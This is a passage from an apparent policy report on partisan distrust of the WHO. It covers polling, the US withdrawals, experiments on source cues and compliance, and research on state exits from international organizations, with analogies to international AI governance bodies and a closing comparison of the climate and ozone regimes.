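Partisan media may have widened the divide. *Navigating Coronavirus Update 06.05.20* (2020), from the progressive polling group Navigator Research, reports a survey of about 1,000 registered voters conducted between 28 May and 1 June. The WHO's net favourability (the favourable share minus the unfavourable share) was +67 among Democrats, +7 among independents and −26 among Republicans. Among Republicans who watched Fox News, a conservative channel, it was −38. Those viewers probably heard more of Trump's criticism, but people who already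 disliked the WHO may also have been more likely to watch Fox.

### Two polls a week apart

The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,500 American adults for *The Economist* on 23–26 May, before the withdrawal announcement, and another 1,500 on 31 May–2 June, after it. YouGov attributed the change between the two polls to Trump's attacks and the announcement. Some of the later figures in the table come from China Daily (2020), a Chinese state newspaper.

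| Answer | Mid-April | 23–26 May | 31 May–2 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable view of the WHO, all adults | 47% | 55% | 43% |
| Unfavourable view, Republicans only | n/a | 57% | 63% |
| Trust the WHO's medical advice, all adults | n/a | 50% | 43% |
| Do not trust its medical advice, all adults | n/a | 27% | 28% |

This appears to be a clear effect of an elite cue. Favourable views fell by twelve points within days of the president's announcement, and unfavourable views rose significantly only among Republicans. In the earlier poll, YouGov had also asked supporters of withdrawal to explain why in their own words. Many, especially Republicans, named China, which was one of Trump's main arguments.

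Several details make Trump's effect on opinion of the WHO less certain. Favourable views fell in every group, including Democrats, who were unlikely to have followed his lead. The favourable share was also unusually high in late May. June's share was only four points below mid-April's, and the overall unfavourable share had fallen from 37% to 35%. Trust in the WHO's advice fell by seven points while distrust rose by one, so most of those who changed their answer became unsure.

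YouGov (2020) interviewed only 368 Republicans in its May poll. If it interviewed a similar number in June, chance alone could shift the result by about seven points, so the six-point rise in unfavourable views among them may not reflect a real change.

The May poll was also an imperfect baseline, because Trump had already halted funding and threatened to leave the WHO, and YouGov's questionnaire asked whether people had heard of the threat. The comparison therefore measures only what the last step added, and could understate the effect of the whole campaign.

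A before-and-after poll also cannot separate the effect of the announcement from that of other events that week. Trump made the announcement in a speech about China and Hong Kong, while protests over the police killing of George Floyd were spreading across the country. YouGov's May questionnaire also covered the United Nations and the CDC. If their ratings fell as far as the WHO's in the following poll, the general mood had probably changed. A fall confined to the WHO would be much better evidence that the announcement acted as a cue.

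Even then, the direction of influence would still be unclear. A politician looking for someone to blame has good reason to pick an organization that their supporters already doubt, and the KFF poll shows that many Republicans doubted the WHO in March.

### Who can change opinion of an international body

An experiment avoids the question of who influenced whom. In January 2015, Dellmuth and Tallberg surveyed 3,270 people in Britain, 3,268 in Germany and 3,135 in the United States. The control group rated its confidence in several international organizations from 0 to 10. Everyone else read a short statement about each organization before rating it.

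The researchers varied whether the statement came from a government, a group of non-governmental organizations or the international organization itself. They also varied whether it addressed how democratically the organization made decisions or how well it solved problems, and whether it was positive or negative. The five organizations were the UN, the European Union, the IMF, the World Trade Organization and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The WHO was not among them, so the results apply to it only by analogy.

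| Message | Change in confidence, compared with no message |
|---|---|
| Criticism, all speakers | −0.28 |
| Praise, all speakers | +0.24 |
| Praise from non-governmental organizations | +0.36 |
| Praise from the organization itself | No reliable effect |

These changes are small on an eleven-point scale, but each followed a single short statement. A president can repeat a criticism for weeks while opponents answer it. The experiment tested neither repetition nor rebuttal, so multiplying 0.28 by the number of Trump's statements would not give a sound estimate of their total effect.

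Governments and non-governmental organizations influenced people's views of international organizations about equally, and both had more influence than international organizations speaking about themselves. In the United States, the government had more influence than either of the other two. Criticism from a government lowered confidence only among people who supported a governing party, and it had a larger effect on people who trusted the government more.

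If the same held in 2020, Trump's criticism should have moved Republicans and left Democrats where they were. The rise in unfavourable views among Republicans fits that prediction, but the fall in favourable views among everyone else does not. In another experiment by Dellmuth and Tallberg, telling people what their party thought about the UN and NATO influenced mainly American Democrats and had little reliable effect on Republicans. This research therefore does not show that Republicans are unusually quick to follow their leaders.

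Statements about procedure and statements about performance had almost identical effects. Trump used both, accusing the WHO of mishandling the outbreak and of favouring China. A body with a good record can therefore still lose public confidence over how it makes decisions, and one with fair procedures can lose it over poor results.

Dellmuth and Tallberg conclude that criticism has a larger effect than praise, but the difference in size is only 0.04 points. Their statistical test measures the 0.52-point gap between criticism and praise, which work in opposite directions, so it does not establish that criticism has the larger effect. When they analyzed speakers separately, praise from governments and non-governmental organizations had slightly larger effects than criticism from the same speakers.

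Criticism had an advantage over praise because people discounted the organizations' praise of themselves but believed them when they admitted faults. An international body under attack may therefore gain more from outside defenders than from defending itself.

Republicans do not seem to have turned against the WHO because it works on public health. Dellmuth and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people compared invented organizations whose features varied at random. Americans had less confidence in an organization if its purpose was climate protection or free trade than if it was peace and security. A public health purpose also lowered confidence in Germany, but the researchers report no such effect in the United States. Although neither party minded its purpose, the WHO lost Republican trust once a president had made it an issue.

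### Reversal and the second withdrawal

Withdrawal requires a year's notice. Trump lost the 2020 election before the year was up, and President Joe Biden reversed the decision in January 2021, according to KFF's *Trump Administration Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* (2025).

Pew Research Center's *4 facts about Americans' views of the World Health Organization* covers opinion in the following years. In February 2021, 55% of Americans said the WHO was handling the pandemic well, up from 46% the previous spring. But the parties remained far apart on how much the United States benefits from belonging to the organization. The table compares these answers with the earlier ones.

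| Date | What respondents said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Trust the WHO for reliable information on coronavirus | 82% | 57% | 25 |
| April–May 2020 | The WHO has done at least a good job on the outbreak | 62% | 28% | 34 |
| February 2021 | The US benefits a great deal or a fair amount from membership | n/a | n/a | 50 |
| April 2024 | The US benefits a great deal or a fair amount from membership | about 79% | 38% | 41 |

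Each of the first three rows uses a different question, so they don't reliably show that the gap steadily widened. Only the last two rows are directly comparable. Between 2021 and 2024, the gap narrowed by nine points. The share of all Americans who saw a benefit also fell, so most of the narrowing must have come from fewer Democrats seeing a benefit, rather than many more Republicans seeing one.

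Pew asked the same question about other organizations in 2024. The partisan gap was 36 points for the UN and 30 for NATO. Four years after Trump's attacks on the WHO, its gap was only five points wider than the UN's. Most of the WHO gap therefore probably reflected views of international cooperation in general. Opinion of the WHO could instead have spread to the UN, but that seems less likely because the dispute over the UN is so old.

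Trump signed an order to withdraw again on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. YouGov's *Do you support or oppose the U.S. withdrawing from the World Health Organization?* (2025) surveyed 3,475 adults the next day and found that 29% supported leaving and 50% opposed it. In June 2020 the split had been 33% to 46%. Both times the president acted against the larger share of the public, but in 2020 his own party's voters backed the withdrawal. The national average was therefore a poor guide to whether the United States would remain a member.

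Republican opposition may also be weaker than polls by party suggest. *Bipartisan Majorities Oppose US Disengaging from UN Agencies*, a survey from after the 2025 orders by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, found that majorities in both parties wanted the United States to belong to the WHO. Unlike ordinary pollsters, the programme usually briefs respondents and shows them arguments from both sides before asking for a decision. Republicans who hear only their own party's case may answer differently.

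The US completed its second withdrawal on 22 January 2026, ending all funding and recalling its staff, according to the *Fact Sheet* from the US health department (HHS). It had been paying an average of about $111 million a year in mandatory dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* reports that the WHO cut its planned base budget by 21%, to $4.2 billion, and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff.

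The WHO does not accept that the exit is complete. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice if it paid what it owed. It still owed about $278 million when it withdrew, and the State Department refused to pay first, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. In May 2026 a committee of the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's members vote, agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the debt remains, which implies that the United States is still a member.

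In the 2025 order, Trump also told the Secretary of State to stop negotiating two sets of international rules and declared that neither would bind the United States. One was the pandemic agreement, a treaty on sharing vaccines, drugs and information about pathogens. The other was a package of amendments to the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report dangerous outbreaks. In July 2025 the administration formally rejected the amendments, arguing that they threatened national sovereignty.

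Other countries adopted the pandemic agreement in May 2025, but a dispute over pathogen sharing and drug patents has since stalled it. The United States also blocked a UN declaration on preparing for pandemics, according to the World Socialist Web Site, a far-left outlet hostile to the administration (*United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration*, 2026). CDC director Erica Schwartz cited that dispute and "divisive ideologies". By then, American objections extended well beyond the WHO's record on COVID-19.

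Argentina followed the United States in withdrawing from the WHO. President Javier Milei's government gave notice on 17 March 2025 and declared the exit effective a year later, citing health sovereignty (Salido, 2026). It planned to remain in the Pan American Health Organization, the regional body for the Americas.

The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, and Argentina, unlike the United States, had not reserved a right to leave. The Assembly therefore took note of Argentina's announcement in May 2026 but declined to recognize the withdrawal (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO*). The WHO had done much the same when seven Soviet-bloc countries tried to leave in 1949 and 1950. It called them "inactive members", and they later returned after paying a fraction of their arrears. Leaving a country's membership unclear is legally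 awkward, but it lets a later government return without having to join again.

### How much was a judgement of performance

Critics of the WHO explain the split more simply, saying Republicans trust it less because it performed badly. Trump argued in 2020 that it had trusted Chinese information too readily. In explaining the 2025 order, the health department cited the WHO's "profound failures" in handling the pandemic, refusal to reform and lack of independence.

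Part of this criticism is well founded. On 14 January 2020 the WHO passed on a preliminary Chinese finding of no clear evidence that the virus was spreading between people. It also publicly praised China's openness, and it waited until 30 January to declare an international emergency.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response conducted the main independent review. Member states requested it in May 2020, and the WHO's director-general chose the panel's chairs, Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. Critics could object to that arrangement, but the panel did criticize the WHO, concluding in May 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the conditions for an emergency declaration by 22 January 2020, eight days before the WHO made one.

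The panel also found that most governments did little after the declaration and wasted February 2020. It traced part of the delay to the WHO's rules, which made it depend on governments for information and barred it from investigating an outbreak inside a country without permission. The panel recommended giving the WHO power to send investigators at short notice and to publish what it learned without a government's approval.

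An AI body that relied on a government or developer for the facts about an incident could face the same accusation of deference. In January 2026 the WHO (2026) conceded that no organization or government "got everything right" but said it stood by its response.

The panel's findings support the complaint about slowness much better than they support withdrawal. They also do not explain why the parties disagreed, because a failure visible to everyone should lower ratings in both parties. Republicans and Democrats must have cared about different failures if performance produced the 34-point gap.

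Even without a cue from President Trump, Republicans may well have been angrier than Democrats about any deference to Beijing by the WHO, because more of them saw China as an enemy. In YouGov's poll of late May 2020, 44% of Republicans called China an enemy of the United States, compared with 17% of Democrats. But Trump had spent years criticizing China, so those opinions were partly the product of earlier cues.

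Comparing the WHO with the CDC gives a rough test of whether Republicans judged the WHO only by its performance. If they had, the CDC should have lost their trust too, because it made a serious and well-publicized mistake when it sent out faulty test kits in February 2020. Yet Republicans trusted the CDC in March, and Pew's spring survey found a partisan gap of only seven points in ratings of public health officials such as those at the CDC. At that point, Trump was attacking the WHO but still ran the government that the CDC belongs to.

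SurveyMonkey's *COVID-19 and Reimagining Work* found that net trust in the CDC fell from 78% to 30% among Republicans between March 2020 and January 2022, but barely changed among Democrats. Overall, trust in the WHO fell by 18 points and trust in the CDC by 22. SurveyMonkey changed its question between the two surveys, from protecting Americans to giving good guidance, so the exact sizes of these drops are unreliable. Even so, the WHO seems to have lost no more trust than the CDC, although President Trump had tried to withdraw the United States from the WHO. Much of the WHO's long-term loss of trust was probably part of a wider Republican turn against health authorities during the arguments over masks, closures and vaccines.

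Democrats' trust can fall just as sharply. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* reports that their trust in the CDC's health recommendations fell from 92% in 2025 to 34% in 2026, a year after Trump's appointees took over. The recommendations changed under the new leaders, so Democrats may have been responding to the advice as well as to the people giving it. These explanations are as hard to separate here as they are for Republicans and the WHO.

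A survey experiment could separate the effect of the WHO's performance from the effect of Trump's criticism. Researchers would describe what the WHO did in January 2020, attribute it to an invented organization, and ask supporters of each party to rate that organization. Half of the respondents would also read that Trump had condemned it. If Republicans rated the invented organization as harshly as the WHO even without reading the criticism, performance would account for most of the split. If the partisan gap appeared only among respondents who read the criticism, the criticism would account for most of it. Nobody appears to have run this experiment on the WHO, so it remains unknown how much of the split reflects the WHO's performance.

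## Whether party distrust lowers compliance

Republicans' distrust of the WHO matters in practice only if it changes what people or governments do. The evidence differs on whether citizens follow its advice, whether governments follow its guidance, and whether states fund it, ratify its agreements and remain members.

### Americans' movements in 2020

The best-known evidence on citizens is *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes* (Gollwitzer, Martel and colleagues, 2020), which used the locations of 15 million smartphones a day to measure how far Americans cut their movement and their visits to non-essential businesses between March and May 2020. Counties that had voted for Trump in 2016 distanced 14% less than counties that had voted for Hillary Clinton. The gap grew over the spring and remained where stay-at-home orders were in force. Distancing was more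 strongly associated with a county's vote than with its infections, population density or median income. Counties where more people watched Fox News also distanced less, and infections and deaths later grew faster in pro-Trump counties.

The 14% appears to be a difference in percentage points. Johns Hopkins' *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes*, a review of the study, gives an average reduction in movement of 24% in Trump-leaning counties and 38% in Clinton-leaning ones. The reduction was more than a third smaller in the Trump-leaning counties. But people in both kinds of county moved around far less than usual, so the parties differed only in how much they complied.

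Johns Hopkins also gives several reasons for caution. Data on counties cannot show what individual Republicans did. People in some counties have to travel further for food or work, and the study's controls for such differences were crude. The researchers had data on state orders but not city or county ones. Most importantly, distrust of authority could have affected both how a county voted and how much its residents moved, in which case the vote would be a sign of the distrust and not a cause of the behaviour. Gollwitzer's team also warned that their results do not show that partisanship caused the difference, according to the research news service Newswise.

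Later studies deal with some of these problems. *Partisan differences in health behaviors can impact respiratory disease dynamics* uses a survey that asked individuals about their own party and behaviour, so it does not have to infer either from county averages.

| Behaviour | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts with other people per day | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Wore a mask, among those who had contacts | 65.6% | 53.8% | 54.8% |
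| Vaccinated by May 2021 | 74.0% | 60.7% | 57.1% |

Party differences therefore exist among individuals too, but on masks and vaccination, independents behaved much more like Republicans than like Democrats. In KFF's March 2020 poll, independents' trust in the WHO was about halfway between that of the two parties. If trust in the WHO had driven these behaviours, independents' behaviour should also have fallen near the middle. The two surveys covered different people at different times, so this is only a hint that something else influenced behaviour.

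Differences in risk do not explain the partisan gap either. *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) combined phone location data with 13,334 survey responses collected between April 2020 and February 2021. The gap lasted throughout, even among people at higher risk of dying from the virus, who had more to gain from precautions.

### Who gave the order

*Who Do You Trust?* (2021) comes closer to measuring compliance because it examines how people responded to a specific instruction. American states issued stay-at-home orders on different dates, so the study compares the change in movement in counties where an order had just taken effect with the change over the same days in counties that had no order yet. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected all counties at once, such as alarming national news. The orders cut movement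 by 23% to 45%.

Within the same state, a 10% higher Democratic vote share was associated with 11% to 19% more compliance. The gap between Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning counties was smaller when a Republican governor issued the order. Because the orders were broadly similar across states, the study attributes this difference to people's greater trust in leaders of their own party.

The comparisons between parties are weaker evidence than the estimate of the orders' effect on movement, because they are descriptive, while the timing of the orders supports a causal claim. Republican governors may have issued their orders later, or in states where the outbreak was at a different stage, and either could narrow the gap.

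*Who Do You Trust?* also covers social trust, meaning trust in other people. Counties with more social trust complied more on average, but they also had a wider compliance gap between Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning counties. Close communities seem to reinforce whatever their members already think of a policy. If so, a distrusted body cannot rely on people's trust in each other to make up for their distrust of it.

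### Conservatism outside the United States

Most of this research is American, and the American pattern does not hold up well in other countries. *Trust in scientific information mediates associations between conservatism and coronavirus responses* (McLamore, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2022), whose studies had 34,710 participants in total, tested whether conservatives trust scientific information about the virus less, whether people who trust it less worry less about infection, and whether people who worry less take fewer precautions.

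In all 19 countries that McLamore's team compared, people who trusted scientific information worried more and complied more. Conservatism was not linked to distrust in every country, and the full chain from conservatism to distrust, less worry and lower compliance appeared only in the United States, Canada and Indonesia. The team also cite earlier research in which German conservatives worried more about infection than other Germans. They suggest that conservatives distrust the science where politicians have made the pandemic a party issue.

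Even in the United States, distrust of the CDC accounted for only part of the link between conservatism and lower worry about infection. In August 2020, 5,750 Americans rated their politics on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative and their worry about infection on a five-point scale. Each step towards the conservative end went with 0.236 points less worry. In the statistical model, lower confidence in the CDC accounted for 0.027 of those points, or about 11%. By November the share had risen to 20%. The correlation between conservatism and confidence in the CDC also strengthened, from −0.25 to −0.37, in the months around the presidential election. Each survey measured everything at one moment, so the results cannot rule out that people who were not worried came to distrust the CDC for saying they should be.

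None of this research shows how much distrust of the WHO contributed to lower compliance. The phone studies recorded votes, and the orders they examined came from governors. McLamore's American surveys asked about the CDC and science. People who distrust the WHO may well also distrust the CDC, dislike government mandates and watch different news, and any of these could explain lower compliance.

A cleaner test would need a case in which the WHO and a national agency gave different advice. This happened in spring 2020, when the CDC recommended cloth face coverings in early April but the WHO did not advise them for the general public until June. Researchers who had asked people beforehand for their views of both organizations could have seen whose advice those people followed.

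### What the WHO's name adds to a message

Experiments can keep the advice the same and change only its source. In April 2022, researchers showed 2,865 American adults four statements about the Omicron variant, copied word for word from the WHO's website. One group read that the guidance came from "public health officials". The others read that it came from the WHO, with one of three descriptions: a neutral one, one mentioning its 8,000 or more professionals, and one mentioning complaints that it deferred to China and was slow to declare an emergency. Everyone then rated how trustworthy the guidelines were on a four-point scale.

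Across the whole sample, neither the source nor the description made a statistically significant difference. When the researchers looked at each party separately, independents who read about the WHO's experts trusted the guidelines more than independents who thought the guidelines came from public health officials. Democrats' ratings barely changed. Republicans rated the guidelines about 0.2 points lower when the WHO's name was on them, and mentioning the experts hardly raised their rating.

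It is hard to explain why Republicans who read the complaints about China did not rate the guidelines lower than Republicans in the "public health officials" group. The researchers suggest that Republicans already believed the WHO was politicized, but in that case the complaints should have left their trust as low as the neutral description did. The party groups were small and the researchers made many comparisons, so they treat these findings as suggestive. A more secure result is that supporters of the two parties scored about equally on a COVID-19 quiz before the experiment, so their disagreement over whom to trust did not come from one side knowing less.

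A WHO endorsement did help in a study of vaccines. Matsumura, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing WHO's influence*, ran a conjoint experiment in November 2020, after drug companies had announced effective vaccines but before any government had approved one of them. They recruited 832 people in Canada, 1,474 in Japan and 1,001 in the United States. Each person judged five pairs of invented vaccines that varied at random in side effects, effectiveness, length of protection and country of origin. Each vaccine also had or lacked the endorsement of the WHO, the CDC, Oxford University and the Gates Foundation.

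People said they would take a vaccine sooner if the WHO had endorsed it. The effect was about the same size as that of the other three endorsers, and it was smaller when more of them had already endorsed the vaccine. Matsumura's team conclude that concerns about the WHO's alleged bias may have been overstated.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. An average effect does not establish that Republicans responded, and the samples were younger and more left-leaning than the population, which weighting only partly corrected. Respondents also saw an explicit "No" where an organization had not endorsed a vaccine, so some of the measured effect may come from alarm at an apparent refusal, which people would seldom see outside a survey. The finding that endorsers can replace one another is more useful, because if one party rejects an international body, a national agency that the party trusts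 could give the same advice with much the same effect.

An endorsement can even do harm. Between 23 May and 6 June 2021, a survey asked 950 adults in Taiwan whether their government should buy COVID-19 vaccines from abroad. The survey randomly varied whether the question described the vaccines as coming from "foreign countries" or from China, and whether it mentioned WHO approval.

| Vaccine | Support without mention of the WHO | Support with WHO approval |
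|---|---|---|
| From foreign countries | 96% | 85% |
| From China | 38% | 48% |

WHO approval raised support for Chinese vaccines by about ten points and lowered support for foreign vaccines by about the same amount. The researchers attribute this to relative trust. Approval helped a Chinese vaccine among people who trusted the WHO more than they trusted China. It hurt a foreign vaccine among people who trusted the WHO no more than they trusted the United States, a main supplier. Taiwan has a particular quarrel with the WHO because China has kept Taiwan out of the World Health Assembly since 2017.

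The wording may also have affected the results. The WHO had approved a Chinese vaccine that May, so a phrase such as "foreign vaccines approved by the WHO" could have made some respondents think of China. Support for foreign vaccines was also already so high that it had little room to rise.

The three experiments conflict less than they seem to. A body's name persuades people who have no settled opinion of it, or who trust it more than what it endorses. It adds little where other trusted sources have already taken a position. An AI body could therefore persuade people while it is little known, but it would lose that advantage once party leaders took sides.

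All three studies also measured what people said they would trust, take or support. Researchers have found that stated intentions to take a vaccine predict actual vaccination fairly well, but stated intentions to follow an unfamiliar body's advice on AI may not predict behavior as well.

### Governments and travel bans

Governments have ignored the WHO on a large scale, and party distrust cannot be the main reason. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the WHO recommended against travel bans, arguing that they do little once a disease is spreading inside a country and disrupt medical supplies. Almost every government imposed travel restrictions anyway, whatever its politics. The member states had helped write the procedures that discouraged such bans.

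Kobayashi and Heinrich (2025), in *Domestic Opposition as Messengers for International Organizations*, ask why voters did not punish governments that ignored expert advice. In many countries, the news hardly mentioned the WHO's position. Opposition parties could have publicized it, but most stayed silent or backed the bans.

To find out what would have happened if they had spoken up, the two researchers surveyed about 3,000 people in each of Britain and the United States. Respondents imagined a future flu pandemic that had already caused 52 cases and two deaths in their country. They read a news story in which the government was planning to ban travel to and from the country where the outbreak began. The researchers randomly varied which party was in government, whether the opposition supported or attacked the ban, and whether the story included the WHO's advice against it.

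Opposition criticism alone lowered support for the ban by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average). When the opposition also cited the WHO, support fell by roughly a further 0.3 standard deviations. People responded in nearly the same way whatever their own party or the critic's. The WHO's advice also affected support when no party took it up. Stories in which both parties backed the ban but the WHO opposed it lowered support at least as much as stories in which only the opposition objected.

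For a short text, the advice had substantial effects on support, but large majorities in both countries still wanted the ban. A government that followed public opinion would still have closed the border.

Citing the WHO also did not make people more confident in the opposition's ability to handle the outbreak. In Britain, an opposition that attacked the ban lost ground to the government. Confidence in the WHO did not rise either. An opposition party can therefore carry an international body's advice to voters but has little political reason to do so.

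Kobayashi and Heinrich repeated the experiment in Britain with a government that leaned against a ban, and then with an outbreak of Ebola, which people fear more than flu. The main pattern mostly held. The effects on support were weaker when the disease was Ebola and the government already opposed closing the border, probably because the WHO then agreed with the government. The WHO's rating rose only in the Ebola version, when the opposition sided with it against a government that wanted a ban.

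The paper is a working draft, and its text and tables are inconsistent about which country had the larger sample. The results found in both countries are therefore more reliable than any difference between them.

The experiments suggest that the founder of an international body has more to fear from its advice going unheard than from distrust. The WHO's advice shifted opinion even among people who had reason to see it as partisan, but in 2020 few voters had heard it. A scientific panel on AI could face the same problem, because governments can ignore a summary report without consequence if no newspaper or party at home quotes it.

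### Why states leave

Leaving an international organization is the clearest form of non-compliance, and it leaves a public record. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) summarizes a dataset of 488 exits since 1914, covering 198 countries and 534 organizations. About a fifth were suspensions, in which the organization pushed a member out. The other 387 were withdrawals, between three and four a year worldwide, and the rate has not risen in recent years.

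The two researchers see withdrawal mainly as a bargaining move. A state becomes unhappy with an organization, fails to change it from inside and threatens to leave. States are more likely to leave when their policy preferences have drifted away from those of other members, or when their power is declining, because their threats will carry less weight later. About 90% of threats don't end in withdrawal, sometimes because the state got what it wanted. In 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail. He cancelled the withdrawal after winning lower costs.

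Populism and nationalism do not systematically predict withdrawal from international organizations. Many populist governments never leave one, and states are no more likely to quit organizations with strong enforcement powers than those with weak powers. For decades after the Second World War, Democratic administrations in the United States withdrew from organizations almost as often as Republican ones.

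US membership in UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has not always followed party lines. Ronald Reagan, a Republican, took the country out in the 1980s, and George W. Bush, also a Republican, rejoined in 2003. Since then membership has followed the party in power. Trump left in 2018, Joe Biden returned in 2023, and Trump's second withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026.

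A change like this in one country can easily be hidden in an average over a century and nearly 200 countries. The finding that ideology rarely drives withdrawal is strong evidence about states in general but weaker evidence about the United States now, which would be the hardest member for an AI body to replace.

The latest planned American withdrawals fit both accounts. In January 2026 Trump announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the United States is staying in the UN itself and in the World Bank, where it has a veto or the largest vote. The bodies it plans to leave tend to be small ones where it has less influence, but they also deal with subjects the administration dislikes, such as development, environmental protection and gender. A body would be at risk for both reasons if the United States had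 little influence in it and Republicans rejected its purpose.

States can also disengage without leaving. *Beyond Exit* (2024) challenges the common belief that populist governments simply leave, and distinguishes four kinds of disengagement. The United States has delayed or withheld its dues to UN bodies, and it stopped the World Trade Organization's appeals body from working by blocking the appointment of judges. Counts of withdrawals include neither action, so a finding that populism does not cause exits doesn't show whether it causes these other forms of non-cooperation.

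About half of the states that leave an organization later return, typically after a change of government or a reform. Most exits prompt no others, but the departure of a powerful state makes further departures more likely. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other countries followed within five years.

When an economically powerful state leaves an international organization, its departure can help the organization survive because the remaining members agree more, but when founding members leave, collapse becomes more likely. If the United States helped to found an AI body and then left, both effects would apply, and these findings do not show which would be stronger.

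### From voters to governments and AI companies

The evidence on distancing and vaccines has little direct bearing on AI, because an AI body would mostly deal with governments and companies. Voters' distrust would affect them through elections, legislatures and budgets.

Elections are one way party distrust might lower compliance. In an experiment just before the 2020 election, researchers asked 1,824 Americans to choose between invented candidates for president in 2028, whose policies and backgrounds varied at random. Some candidates wanted to leave an imperfect international organization and others wanted to stay. Republicans were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate who wanted to leave. Democrats were 6 to 10 points less likely to do so, and independents 4 to 5 points.

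Proposing withdrawal from an international organization won candidates votes among Republicans and lost them votes elsewhere, so it would probably help more in a Republican primary than in a general election. When researchers asked directly, 65% of Americans preferred to stay in imperfect organizations, though the WHO withdrawals showed that a president can act against such a majority. In related experiments, describing a withdrawal as good for the national interest raised support for it, mainly among independents.

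These respondents were thinking about international organizations in general. A candidate would gain little from attacking a UN panel on AI while hardly anyone knows it exists. That could change quickly if the panel criticized a well-known company or a government policy.

Legislatures give a distrustful minority more power than elections do. The US Senate can approve a treaty only by a two-thirds vote, so 34 senators can block one if all 100 vote. A treaty on AI would need support from both parties, and distrust within one of them could be enough to stop it. Funding, by contrast, depends on yearly votes in Congress, so an international body can lose American money whenever a party that opposes it controls the decision, even if the United States remains a member.

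A president can abandon an informal arrangement without asking Congress, and most existing AI bodies are not based on a treaty. The withdrawals that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted involved formal organizations, most of which require a departing member to wait six months to a year. That delay gives the other members time to negotiate, or a new government time to reverse the decision. A state could leave the network of AI institutes by sending a letter or not attending the next meeting.

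The members of the UN scientific panel on AI are experts rather than states, so a state cannot withdraw from it in the ordinary sense. This gives the panel only limited protection, because a government can still refuse to fund it, discourage its own scientists from serving, or vote against renewing its mandate. The American list of 66 organizations to withdraw from included the UN University, which also has no member states.

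A government may reject a limit on AI because it fears that a rival will not observe it, but cite public distrust because that sounds better. If withdrawal is usually a bargaining move, the clearest warning sign is that a government's aims have moved away from those of the other members. Voters' distrust may make such a government's threat to leave more credible, since other members will believe that leaving would do it little political harm at home.

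The largest gap in the evidence is on companies. The studies of phones, vaccines, travel bans and withdrawals did not observe them, so it is not established whether a company complies less with a body that one party rejects.

Reasoning alone can't settle whether party distrust lowers compliance. A developer that depends on government contracts might avoid cooperating with a body that the government has denounced, even if the developer's engineers respect the body's work. But it might cooperate anyway if it also sells in countries whose regulators rely on the body's findings, because running separate safety procedures for each market is expensive. Firms also have nonpolitical reasons to report incidents or accept tests, such as the risk of lawsuits or the demands of insurers and large customers. Those reasons would remain after a change of government, although they may be too weak to make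 a firm delay a profitable product.

Direct evidence would have to come from the firms' own conduct. Researchers could record which models each leading developer gave to the American and British testing institutes, how early, and with what restrictions. They could then compare its cooperation before and after a change of government in either country. If a developer withdrew from the American institute but kept working with the British one, its home government's attitude would be a likely cause. There are only a few leading developers, and they keep many of these arrangements private, so researchers would get case studies rather than a reliable average, though they would still learn more about firms than they could from public polls.

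## Climate and ozone bodies compared

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known case of companies changing their products to meet an international agreement. Governments adopted it in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Republicans and Democrats in the US Senate have both voted for it, and the United States is still a member. By contrast, the United States has left the Paris Agreement on climate change, and President Trump has ordered it out of the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments.

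The climate and ozone regimes began under the UN within a few years of each other, and both depend on scientists' assessments of the atmosphere. Comparing them helps rule out some explanations of why climate became a partisan issue in the United States and ozone mostly did not.

### How the IPCC was built to be neutral

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. The Reagan administration was among those that wanted a panel answering to governments rather than one run by independent scientists, so the IPCC's members are states. The IPCC does no research itself. Volunteer scientists assess published studies and write three main reports, on climate science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (cutting emissions).

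Governments and scientists take turns:

1. Governments agree on an outline for each report.
2. Governments and observer organizations nominate authors. A bureau, which governments elect, chooses among them.
3. The authors write several drafts, on which outside experts and governments comment.
4. Government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects. Authors attend, and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters.
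5. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without editing its text.

IPCC reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Authors can say how far emissions would have to fall to limit warming to 1.5°C, but they can't tell governments to make the cuts. The UN scientific panel on AI has a similar rule, but governments do not approve its findings.

This procedure is slow. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, and Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicized. But the procedure also makes it hard for governments to claim that they had no say, though they can still distance themselves from the findings. In October 2018, during Trump's first term, American delegates did not block the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, but the State Department then said that accepting the report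 did not mean endorsing its findings.

### An approval dispute in Berlin

In April 2014 delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's mitigation report. The draft included figures that grouped countries by income and showed emissions growing fastest in upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China. The UN climate convention instead divided countries into developed and developing, and gave developed countries the main duty to cut emissions. Several developing countries objected that the income groups could weaken their position in the talks due to end in Paris the following year.

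Approval requires consensus, so the delegates removed the figures from the summary. The figures remained in the full report and in a longer technical summary that governments do not edit line by line.

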